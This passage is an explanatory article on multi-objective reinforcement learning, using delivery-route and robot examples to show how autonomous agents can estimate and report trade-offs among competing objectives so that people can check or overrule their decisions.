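# How AI agents can report the trade-offs among competing objectives in their decisions

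## What is a trade-off report, and why is one score not enough?

A trade-off report shows how each option open to an autonomous agent would affect each of the agent's goals, and why the agent chose the option it did. An autonomous agent here means a computer system that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a delivery scheduler, a warehouse robot or a dam controller. An option is any action or plan the agent could carry out. The report may be a table, a chart or a few sentences. The people responsible for the agent use it to check a decision, overrule it or change the agent's priorities.

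Trade-off reports are needed because practical goals tend to conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Storing more water through winter and spring helps farmers in the irrigation season but raises the risk of a flood, and the same gates must also serve power production and boat traffic.

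Much of the research on such agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard form, the reward is a single number, called a scalar. An engineer building the reservoir controller would typically add together a large penalty for floods, a bonus for power output and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, train the agent on the total, and adjust the penalties and bonus until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. A single score can steer an agent, but researchers disagree about whether it can do everything else one might want of it, and the answer affects what an agent can report.

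### Four delivery routes

Suppose a dispatch agent at a delivery firm picks a route for a van. It has three objectives: the cost of the trip, minor incidents such as scraped mirrors, and carbon dioxide emissions. Less is better on all three. An objective is one thing that the agent should achieve or avoid and that someone measures separately from the others.

| Route | Cost (euros) | Minor incidents per 10,000 trips | CO2 (kg) |
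|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2.0 | 12 |
| B | 46 | 1.2 | 10 |
| C | 55 | 0.9 | 6 |
| D | 58 | 1.3 | 11 |

Each row is a value vector: the list of an option's estimated results, one number per objective. How an agent arrives at such estimates is a separate problem, and for now the figures count as correct. When an agent acts over many steps, its options are usually policies, meaning rules that say which action to take in each situation, and each entry in the vector is an expected total over time. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write it as

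$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \mid \pi\right]$$

Here π is the policy, **r** is the list of rewards the agent receives at one step, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is the standard reinforcement learning formula, except that **r** and **V** are lists.

Route B is 12 euros cheaper than route D, has a slightly lower incident rate and emits a kilogram less, so nobody who wants less of all three has a reason to take D. D is called a dominated option because another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C also dominates D. None of A, B and C dominates another, because A is the cheapest, C is the safest and cleanest, and B is between them on all three objectives. These three routes make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates.

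Dominance can only narrow the routes down to the front. To pick one route from the front, the agent needs a utility function, a rule that turns a value vector into one number so that options can be ranked. The simplest is a weighted sum, in which each objective has a weight that sets how much one unit of it counts against one unit of another. Suppose the firm prices one unit of the incident rate at 10 euros. A route's total is then its cost, plus 10 times its incident rate, plus its CO2 in kilograms times the firm's price per kilogram. The agent picks the route with the lowest total.

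| Route | Total with CO2 at €0.50 per kg | at €1.50 | at €2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 78 | 84 |
| B | 63 | 73 | 78 |
| C | 67 | 73 | 76 |

The agent sends the van along route B if CO2 is priced at 50 cents a kilogram, and along route C if it is priced at 2 euros. It never chooses D, whatever the price. B and C tie at 1.50 euros, which is the break-even value of the CO2 price, where the preferred option changes.

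The weight on incidents is also worth checking. The unit is one incident per 10,000 trips, so a firm that pays 10 euros a trip to avoid one unit is paying 100,000 euros to avoid one incident, which may be as minor as a scraped mirror. A manager who noticed that might want to lower the weight. With CO2 at 50 cents, route A has the lowest total once the incident price falls below 6.25 euros. A manager who saw only the number 63 could not notice any of this.

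### What the total leaves out

Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, base their case for separate objectives on this gap. An agent with a single score can explain an action only by saying that it had a higher expected reward than the alternatives. For the dispatch agent, that explanation would be "B scored 63, A scored 66 and C scored 67", which doesn't show whether B's advantage came from money, safety or emissions. An agent that holds a value vector for each option can report the expected result on every objective, then show that the chosen compromise ranks first under the user's own utility function, which links the choice to preferences stated beforehand.

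Mannion and colleagues also question where scores come from. A stock-trading agent has a natural reward, profit in dollars, but there is no natural unit for the penalty when a self-driving car hits street furniture. They ask whether that penalty should be 10, 100 or 1,000,000, and observe that designers choose the scale with little justification. If the scale is arbitrary, so is the gap between two scores, and a listener learns very little from hearing it.

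Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. A robot with a single score can say that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. A robot with separate objectives could say that swerving would have almost eliminated the chance of damaging the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then disagree in two ways. The robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, which is an error in one entry of the value vector and calls for better data or more training. Or the estimate may have been right, but the owner may think the vase mattered more than a 0.5% risk of a harmless bump. In that case the fault lies in the utility function, and fixing it calls for a conversation about priorities.

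All of this is reasoning from examples, and neither work tests whether people given the longer answer catch more errors. Using a single total also doesn't always prevent an agent from reporting the parts. The dispatch agent's total of 63 is the sum of three known parts, and an engineer who kept them could print them alongside the total. But if the agent receives only the sum while it learns, it learns to estimate only the sum and has no parts to print when it makes a decision.

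Many systems learn from a single score. Standard training from human feedback, a common way to shape language models, turns people's comparisons of answers into one scalar reward. *LEMUR* (2026) argues that this can merge distinct criteria, and proposes learning a separate reward from each stream of feedback. According to *TREX* (Rajapakse, 2026), current explanation methods for reinforcement learning also typically assume a single scalar reward, and don't account for distinct objectives or users' preferences among them.

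Weights are also hard to choose in practice, because results do not change smoothly with them. Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer who wants twice the power output cannot get it by doubling the reward for power. In the route example, B still wins when the CO2 price rises from 50 cents to 1 euro, but raising the price from 1.40 to 1.60 euros cuts emissions by 4 kg. Anyone who sets the price without seeing the options is guessing at its effect, and that person is usually an engineer, not the government, firm or household that will live with the outcome. Hayes and colleagues point to two successive studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than any from the first.

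### The case for a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, defends the opposing view. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise the reward an agent receives in its environment. Its main example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. From that reward alone, AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, without anyone listing these as objectives or assigning them weights.

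They say that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as the totals of 63 and 67 do. They also say that a method designed for the special case of several objectives will usually not generalise, while a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward will cover the special cases too.

Vamplew contributed to several of the works on the other side and led the direct reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper reverses the point about generality, arguing that the single reward is the special case. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but the reverse does not hold.

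They also deny that weighted combinations are always enough. Some options on a Pareto front lie in a concave stretch, and no set of weights in a weighted sum will select them. The delivery routes show this if the firm ignores incidents and considers only cost and CO2. Route B is still on the front, because it is cheaper than C and cleaner than A. But B beats A only when a kilogram of CO2 costs more than 3 euros, and beats C only when it costs less than 2.25. No price satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum selects B. Yet a dispatcher would choose B by following the sensible rule "spend at most 50 euros, and within that emit as little as possible".

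How much harm this does in practice depends heavily on the task and on how the harm is measured. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game with a concave front in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the number of steps needed to reach it. They used 11 weightings of the two objectives, scoring actions by a weighted sum in some runs and by distance from an ideal point in others, and compared these agents with an algorithm that keeps several policies at once and needs no weights. Across their tasks, the score-based agents favoured some regions of the front and often failed to retain good solutions they had found during learning. But in Deep Sea Treasure, all the methods finished close together on a common measure, the volume of outcome space that a set of solutions covers, though the weight-free algorithm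 got there sooner.

Vamplew and colleagues name lexicographic ordering as another gap in single scores. Under this rule, an agent compares options on safety first and considers cost only to break ties. With only four routes, a huge weight on incidents would give the same ranking, but no single number can represent the rule over a continuous range of outcomes.

A single score also makes it harder to adapt when priorities change. If the firm raises its CO2 price from 50 cents to 2 euros, an agent that has learned each objective separately can recalculate the totals and switch to C immediately, but one trained only on the old total must learn again.

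In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examined exactly when a single reward is enough. They started from an earlier claim by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and prove that, on their reading of the claim, a standard reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Completeness means that any two outcomes can be compared, even if the result is indifference. Transitivity means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Independence means that mixing two outcomes with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. Continuity means that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those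 two is exactly as good as it. The fifth axiom, which they introduced, governs how much a preference shrinks when something else happens first.

Ordinary goals can break these rules. Suppose the firm requires incidents to average no more than 1.0 per 10,000 trips and, within that limit, wants the lowest cost. It prefers C to A because A is over the limit. Now suppose a foot courier, who costs 80 euros and causes no incidents, takes half the deliveries. Splitting deliveries between A and the courier averages exactly 1.0 incidents at 60 euros, while splitting them between C and the courier averages 0.45 at 67.50 euros. Both mixes meet the limit, so the firm now prefers the cheaper one, which uses A, and this violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct an abstract example of the same kind. A defender of single rewards can reply that preferences which break the axioms are irrational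 and not worth expressing, but that reply is hard to defend to someone who has set a safety limit.

Some researchers at DeepMind have also raised doubts. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), two of them at the company, single out completeness, the assumption that every pair of outcomes is comparable. Anyone who uses a scalar reward accepts this assumption and so rules out the view, respectable in ethics, that goods such as happiness and justice have no common measure. They would keep scalar rewards but want designers to know what is lost by using them. Silver has since softened his position a little. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that pursuing one fixed signal does not appear to produce an AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. They propose a neural network that selects and combines many measured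 signals according to the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The network still outputs one number, so a trade-off report would have to be extracted from the network itself.

### Choosing and reporting

Much of this dispute is about whether one number can make an agent act well. But a reward can do that without helping the agent report its reasons at all. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a clear example. For any fixed policy that responds only to the current situation, we can define a reward of +1 for doing what the policy prescribes and −1 for anything else. An agent that maximises this reward will behave exactly as intended, but the only reason it can give for an action is that the policy prescribed it.

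Advocates of value vectors also think an agent needs a ranking rule. Roijers and colleagues say that before anyone acts, someone reduces the vector to a single utility, even if only in their head. They dispute when this should happen and who should do it. They describe a transport planner who must balance delays against pollution. If the price of pollution credits changes daily, the planner can compute a set of good plans in advance and use each day's price to select one. If a new rail line would spoil a view, the view may have no price, and the choice may fall to a committee whose members disagree. Such people find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, so the software should discard the options that would lose under any weights and show the rest.

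The dispatch agent needs a total to choose a route, but to explain its choice it also needs to show each route's cost, incident rate and emissions, the prices it put on incidents and CO2, and the routes it rejected. With CO2 priced at 50 cents per kg, its report might read: "Route B: 46 euros, 1.2 incidents per 10,000 trips, 10 kg of CO2. Route C would cost 9 euros more. Its lower incident rate and emissions are worth 5 euros at current prices. C becomes the better choice if CO2 costs more than 1.50 euros per kg." A manager can then dispute the incident rate or the price put on incidents, or accept both and ask why a fifth route wasn't considered.

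## How does an agent estimate what an action does to each objective?

A dispatch agent that reports 46 euros, 1.2 incidents per 10,000 trips and 10 kg of CO2 for a route has to estimate those figures. The effects of a decision don't all arrive at once. After a van turns onto a ring road, there are more choices to make further on, and much of the turn's effect depends on them. Averages from past trips are therefore not enough, and the agent needs a method that credits later effects to the present action, separately for each objective.

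### From immediate effects to expected totals

The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It has a set of actions and a set of states, which for the van might include its position, the traffic and the parcels on board. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function gives the immediate result of the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. The model also includes the probabilities of the possible starting states and the discount factor γ. The multi-objective version changes only the reward function, which returns a list with one number per objective.

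For policies that look only at the current state, Roijers and colleagues give a recursion called the Bellman equation. They write it for a single reward, but it holds for each entry of a list:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[\mathbf{R}(s,a,s') + \gamma \mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, T is the transition function, **R** is the list of immediate rewards, and s′ is the next state. For each objective, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and the states that might follow.

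To compare actions, the agent also needs their Q-values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the Q-value of an action as the expected return from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards. In a trade-off report, the figures for each action are a vector of Q-values, one per objective.

A planning agent has the transition and reward functions, so it can calculate these values directly, for instance by working backwards from the end of the trip. Any errors in those functions carry over into the values. A learning agent lacks the functions and has to estimate the values by trying actions. After each step, it moves its old estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus its current estimate for the next state. Its estimates are less reliable where it has less experience, which is a particular problem for trade-off reports because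 the agent has usually had the least practice with the options it rejects.

### Two turns, three objectives

Suppose a van leaving the depot can turn towards the town centre or onto the ring road. Traffic beyond the bridge in the town centre is clear on 75% of trips and congested on the rest. The ring road leads to a junction where the agent must choose between a toll tunnel and a hill road.

| Stretch | Cost (euros) | Minor incidents per 10,000 trips | CO2 (kg) |
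|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre to the bridge | 20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Bridge to customer, clear | 8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Bridge to customer, congested | 16 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Ring road to the junction | 24 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Junction to customer by tunnel | 12 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Junction to customer by hill road | 6 | 0.8 | 5 |

The firm again prices one unit of the incident rate at 10 euros and a kilogram of CO2 at 50 cents. The trip is short, so later effects count in full.

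The agent starts with the last stretches. Beyond the bridge, the expected cost is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10 euros, and the same weighted average gives 0.5 incidents and 5 kg. The agent then adds the figures for the stretch before the bridge to get the totals for turning towards the town centre. At the junction on the other side, it converts all three objectives to euros and adds them up. The tunnel comes to 15 euros and the hill road to 16.50, so the policy takes the tunnel.

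| Turn at the depot | Cost (euros) | Incidents per 10,000 trips | CO2 (kg) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre | 30 | 1.3 | 10 | 48 |
| Ring road | 36 | 0.4 | 8 | 44 |

The agent takes the ring road. It can report that this costs 6 euros more than driving through the town centre but lowers the incident rate by 0.9 and emissions by 2 kg. Together, these two reductions are worth 10 euros at current prices.

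### The figures for an action depend on what follows it

The 36 euros are the cost of turning onto the ring road and then taking the tunnel. If the agent took the hill road instead, the same turn at the depot would lead to 30 euros, 1.0 incidents and 11 kg of CO2. The ring road would then cost no more than the town centre and emit more CO2 instead of less. The effect of taking the ring road is therefore undefined until someone specifies what the agent does next.

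For the same reason, a figure for an action and a figure for a policy describe different things. The Q-values for the town centre show what happens if the agent goes that way once and then behaves as usual, not what would happen if it went that way every day, which could wear out the vans or change the schedule for later deliveries. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas that connect the two. The value of a policy in a state is the average of the Q-values of the actions it takes there. Subtracting that average from one action's Q-values gives the gain or loss on each objective from taking that action once instead of following the policy.

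Some tools let users test longer departures from an agent's chosen actions. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models answer questions about a trained controller, and tested it on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks and two pumps. A user can ask what would happen if the controller held a different pump setting for a whole interval, or if a simple on-off rule replaced the controller. The system simulates each alternative. It also breaks a Q-value down by time and objective, so that an engineer can see when to expect each effect.

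The period over which an agent measures an effect can change how harmful the effect looks. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes three employees who share three tasks involving toxic substances. Ignoring random variation, one employee receives a dose of 28 on the worst task, 10 on the next and 4 on the mildest. If that employee rotates evenly, the average is 14 a day, but every third day the dose exceeds 25, the point where the example's curve for immediate harm is steepest. An employer needs the daily doses to prevent immediate harm and the total over months or years to assess long-term exposure.

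### Learning each part separately

Engineers often build a reward by adding up parts that they could have kept separate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) cites a well-known agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward summed more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. In the paper's method, the agent receives each part separately. It learns a Q-value for each reward type, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest sum. The reward types already share a scale, so the sum needs no separate weights. The van's agent would first put a price on each part, then choose the action with the lowest total.

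The difficulty lies in what each part assumes about later actions. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, their method updates the Q-value for reward type c as follows:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})\right], \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{k} Q_k(s',a')$$

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The term a⁺ is the next action with the highest total value across all reward types. Every part uses the same a⁺, so all the parts estimate rewards for the same future behavior. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part converges to its correct value under the best overall policy if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough.

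An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), lets each part use whichever next action is best for that part alone. For the van, it would estimate the ring road's cost as if the van then took the hill road, and its incidents and emissions as if the van then took the tunnel. The estimates would be 30 euros, 0.4 incidents and 8 kg, a combination no real trip can achieve. The ring road would seem to match the town centre on cost and beat it on the other two objectives, so the agent would report no trade-off.

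Juozapaitis and colleagues found this error in Cliffworld, a small grid game with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. One square below the treasure, the HRA agent moved right, into a wall, and stayed there until the game ended. The researchers could see why from its separate Q-values. Collecting the treasure ends the game, so moving up meant giving up the gold. Moving right seemed to keep both available, because the agent estimated the gold value as if it would later go to the gold, and the treasure value as if it would later go to the treasure. The game was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values of each agent's policy. HRA's estimates stayed far from those values, while the error of the researchers' own method fell almost to zero.

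A third method, SARSA, learns from the actions the agent takes during training, including random experiments. If the van tried the hill road on one training trip in ten, SARSA would estimate the ring road at 35.40 euros, 0.46 incidents and 8.3 kg, although the finished agent would always use the tunnel. In Cliffworld this made little difference, and SARSA's estimates were also close to the true values.

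Separate values exposed other faults when the team trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The team split the reward into eight parts, four of which were hints that engineers had added to speed up learning, such as a bonus for being near the landing pad. Close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the hints about speed and distance almost entirely determined the agents' choices. Some of HRA's estimates for penalties were large positive numbers, even though penalties can only subtract points. The researchers traced these to small errors early in training that later updates had amplified. A single total would have hidden the wrong signs. However, these case studies come from the method's developers, and finding a bug took an expert who knew what the separate values should look like.

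### One policy or many

Suppose the manager asks what the agent would do if a unit of the incident rate were worth 5 euros instead of 10. If the agent applies the new price to its stored figures, the town centre looks better, at 41.50 euros against 42 for the ring road. But the stored figures for the ring road assume the tunnel, which costs 14 euros at the new price, while the hill road costs 12.50. An agent that planned again from scratch would take the ring road and then the hill road, for a total of 40.50 euros. The stored figures also give the wrong break-even price, because they favour the town centre once the incident price falls below 5.56 euros, whereas an agent that planned again would choose it only below 1.67.

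This limit applies to *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026), which uses 95 matches from Japan's J1 League to estimate how much of several tactically useful quantities will follow each player's action. The weights on these quantities are kept separate from the estimates, so an analyst can change the weights and rank the actions again. But the estimates come from what the players went on to do in those matches, so re-ranking only shows how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. It doesn't give the value of a policy that players might learn under the new weights.

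Their results also suggest that the assumptions behind such estimates can strongly affect them. A baseline that valued each player independently ranked running forward highest in 99.21% of situations away from the ball. A method designed around interaction among players, using the same description of the game, ranked its most common direction highest in only 17.63%. The second result is more believable as football, but greater variety doesn't prove that the values are accurate.

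What an agent can report about other priorities therefore depends on how many policies it has learned. The simplest multi-objective learner, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, stores Q-values as vectors and applies one fixed utility function to choose each action. For each objective, it has estimates of the result of taking each alternative action and then following its current policy, but it has none for the policy it would have learned under other weights.

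Other methods learn a set of policies. Outer-loop methods run a single-policy learner repeatedly with different weights. Inner-loop methods, such as Pareto Q-learning, keep several vectors for each action and discard the dominated ones. The van's agent would store two vectors for the ring road, one for each way of continuing, and could answer the manager's question correctly without planning again. A person can also choose directly from the set. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika et al., 2024) helps with that choice by summarising the policies' expected returns on each objective and how they behave in important situations.

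*GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that learning and storing many Pareto-optimal solutions takes a lot of computation and memory, especially when there are many objectives. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) instead learn a small set of basis policies and use whichever scores best under the current weights. They measured how far the best policies for a range of weights lay from any mixture of the basis policies. In a small tabular problem, the average gap shrank from 0.186 with three basis policies to 0.000145 with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, it shrank only from 0.443 with three to 0.231 with 15. A report built on a few stored policies could therefore miss good alternatives for the robot.

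*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts learning many separate policies with the main alternative, a single network that takes the weights as an input. In principle, the network changes its behaviour when the manager enters a new incident price. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that such an agent can ignore the weights and still do well on standard tests. One common test picks the best of all the outcomes an agent produced for each set of weights, then averages the results. It gives credit for a good low-emission trip even if the agent made that trip when told to save money. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking whether results follow the weights, for instance by ranking the weights on CO2 from low to high and comparing that order with the order of the emission results. Without a check like this, the agent's statement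 of what it would do under other priorities may be wrong.

| What the agent has learned | What it can report about another action now | What it can report about other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, from a single total | One total per action | Nothing reliable without retraining |
| One policy, with separate objectives | A figure per objective, assuming its current policy afterwards | Its old figures at new prices, which may point to the wrong choice |
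| Many policies | A figure per objective for each stored way of continuing | The results of the stored policy that best fits the new weights |
| One policy that takes weights as an input | A figure per objective for the weights it was given | Estimates for any weights, provided its behaviour responds to them |

### Tracing a trade-off to habits

Value vectors show the results of an action or policy, but not which of the agent's behaviours produce them. *TREX*, which Rajapakse and colleagues released in March 2026, looks for those behaviours in a trained agent. It removes one kind of behaviour at a time from the examples used to train an imitator of that agent, then measures how the imitator's results change on each objective.

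The team tested the method on three simulated robots, including a two-legged runner that must balance speed against energy use. For each of three weightings of the objectives, they recorded 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with the agent acting at random 5% of the time. They cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 20 steps and used the agent's own network to turn each stretch into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar stretches. They trained a smaller imitator on all the recordings, and further imitators that each had one cluster left out of their training data.

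The runner's behaviour fell into three clusters when speed and energy saving had equal weights. The returns below are in the simulator's reward units, and higher is better for both objectives.

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Change in speed | Change in energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 | | |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | +34% | −15% |
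| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | +24% | −6% |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | −29% | +11% |

Cluster 0 seems to slow the runner and save energy, while cluster 2 makes it fast. This fits the recordings, where the runner takes small, slow hops in cluster 0 and long strides in cluster 2. The paper's discussion section states the opposite effect for removing cluster 0, but its figures and its description of the movements agree with the table above. When speed had three times the weight of energy saving, removing any one cluster changed either return by less than 5%, so the method explained little about that version of the runner.

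TREX combines each pair of changes into an attribution score. It first calculates the relative loss on an objective from removing a cluster, using the imitator trained on everything as the baseline. A negative loss means that the return rose.

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_k - R^i_c}{R^i_k}$$

The paper prints the score as |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR¹|, with the first objective in both terms. This must be a misprint, since with equal weights every score would be zero. The second term should contain the second objective:

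$$\text{RAS}(c) = \left|w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2\right|$$

The corrected formula still doesn't produce the runner's published scores. For cluster 0 it gives |0.5 × (−0.340) − 0.5 × 0.148| = 0.244, but the paper reports 0.488, which is the result without the weights. Most scores for the other two robots do include the weights, so the difference affects comparisons between robots. At equal weights, the swimming robot's highest published score is 0.363, which is lower than the runner's published 0.488 but higher than the corrected 0.244.

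An important habit can also have a low score. The third robot, which has four legs, earns one reward for moving along the x-axis and another for moving along the y-axis. When the two rewards were weighted equally, removing one of the robot's clusters cut both returns by 13 to 14%, yet the cluster scored only 0.004 because the two losses cancelled out. In that cluster the robot was moving quickly along the diagonal, which served both objectives. The score measures how far a habit shifts the balance between objectives, so anyone using it should also look at the change in each return.

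All the evidence comes from simulated bodies with two objectives each. The imitators also behave differently from the agent they imitate. Before the team removed anything, the runner's imitator earned about 10% less for speed than the original agent at equal weights, and at one setting the swimmer's imitator earned 36% more for its first objective. Some of the changes that TREX attributes to habits are no larger than these gaps. The paper gives one return per policy and doesn't show how returns vary across repeated training runs, so some differences could be due to chance. Each extra cluster also requires another round of training.

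Removing one cluster at a time can miss habits that matter only in combination. To address this, Zhang and colleagues fit a model to estimated performance across many subsets of recordings, which can capture stretches that reinforce or undermine each other. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, repeated work on the method that TREX adapts and confirmed that it was effective, but participants found its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

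### What the agent has no figures for

All of these methods estimate quantities that someone has already chosen to measure. If the tunnel route passes a hospital and night deliveries wake the patients, the van's report will still list only cost, incidents and CO2. More training can make those three estimates more accurate, but it can't add one for noise. A manager who knows the road may notice the omission, but the agent can't estimate noise until someone defines a measure and supplies data on it.

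Once engineers have combined the parts of a reward into a total, the parts are also hard to recover. Mannion and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for an agent that receives only the total to work out which aspects of its behaviour earned which part of it. Some methods learn to split a single reward into features and weights, but Hayes and colleagues warn that in many real problems this means discarding information to build the total and then recovering only some of it from data.

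The loss is less serious if the original reward code still exists. In Kim and colleagues' system, a language model reads the code, identifies the parts of the reward, and rewrites the function to return each one separately. A simulation then adds up each part over the agent's likely future, without retraining the agent. This method needs both the code and a simulator. It doesn't work for most reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers, because they usually have no separate terms in their code and no separate outputs.

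## Which rejected alternatives should the agent show, and how can it justify its choice?

An agent that plans trips through a building or a city may have thousands of options, more than anyone will read about. Removing the dominated options helps, but the Pareto front can still be long, and neighbouring options on it may differ by only a second of travel time. So the agent needs a rule for picking a few rejected options to show, and a way to explain why it rejected each one.

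A contrastive explanation compares a choice with a specific rejected option. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) separates methods that contrast the outcomes of actions from methods that contrast objectives. Trade-off reports need methods that contrast objectives.

### One rival for each objective

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a method for a robot that delivers packages inside a building. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid hitting obstacles, and avoid driving through occupied areas, which disturbs people. It can drive at full or half speed, and at full speed it risks a collision wherever there are obstacles. Its planner adds up the three objectives with fixed weights and picks the policy with the lowest total.

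The wording of the report depends on how the designers measure each objective. Collisions are events, so the robot reports how many it expects, such as 0.8. Travel time has a standard unit, so the robot reports 10 minutes. Intrusiveness has no unit, so the designers have to invent penalties for public, semi-private and private areas. The planner needs those penalties, but a total of 7 points would mean nothing to a person in the building. The robot instead reports the number of locations at each level of severity, such as five where it is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. These counts are easy to understand, but they leave out how much worse the designers scored a private area than a public one, and that scoring can change the choice just as a weight can.

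To find rivals, the robot takes one objective at a time and demands a set improvement on it. If the chosen plan scores D on objective i and the required improvement is δ, a rival may score at most θ = D − δ. The robot then solves the planning problem again under that limit:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\,C^{(i)}(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\,q_i(s,a) \le \theta_i$$

x is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, and q is the amount of objective i that the action adds. C is the usual weighted cost, except that objective i now has only a small weight. Other constraints ensure that the plan starts at the robot's position and ends at its destination. The result is the plan that does best on the remaining objectives while achieving the required improvement in objective i. The robot repeats the search for each objective, so three objectives yield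 at most three alternatives. If it can't improve on an objective, it reports that its chosen plan already has the best possible value for that objective.

Standard solutions to this kind of constrained problem can include a random choice between two paths. Sukkerd and colleagues add constraints that rule this out, because the robot makes the trip only once and a single path is easier to describe.

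The delivery firm's dispatch agent could use the same search. It chose route B with incidents priced at 10 euros each and CO2 at 50 cents a kilogram. A search for a cheaper route finds A, and searches for fewer incidents and for lower emissions both find C. None of the searches finds route D, because it is dominated.

For each rejected alternative, the agent fills in a template stating how much it would gain on one objective by choosing that alternative, how much it would lose on others, and that the gain is not worth the loss. For route A, the gain is 6 euros, and the loss is 0.8 on the incident rate and 2 kg of CO2.

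If the required improvement is tiny, the search may return a path that is two seconds faster than the chosen one and otherwise almost identical. A user can't learn from such a pair whether the robot would spend five extra minutes to avoid a likely collision. But if the required improvement is very large, there may be no plan that achieves it, which leaves the user with nothing to compare. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing alternatives that miss the target improvement instead of excluding them, provided they do no worse than the chosen plan on the objective being improved. They leave the size of the target and the penalty to the designer, and mention that the target could come from a user's question.

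### Do these comparisons help people judge a plan?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method on 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, to treat as their own priorities. They then saw three maps, each with a plan from the robot, and judged whether that plan was the best available at those prices. It was the best for half of the questions, and for the rest the robot had weighted the objectives differently.

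Everyone saw the plan on the map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half of the participants also saw one to three alternative plans with the explanatory sentences. The researchers excluded seven people who failed an arithmetic check or an easy question, which left 99 participants and 297 answers.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion describes it that way. The published coefficients give the probabilities:

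$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.75\, +\, 1.34E\, -\, 1.01M)}}$$

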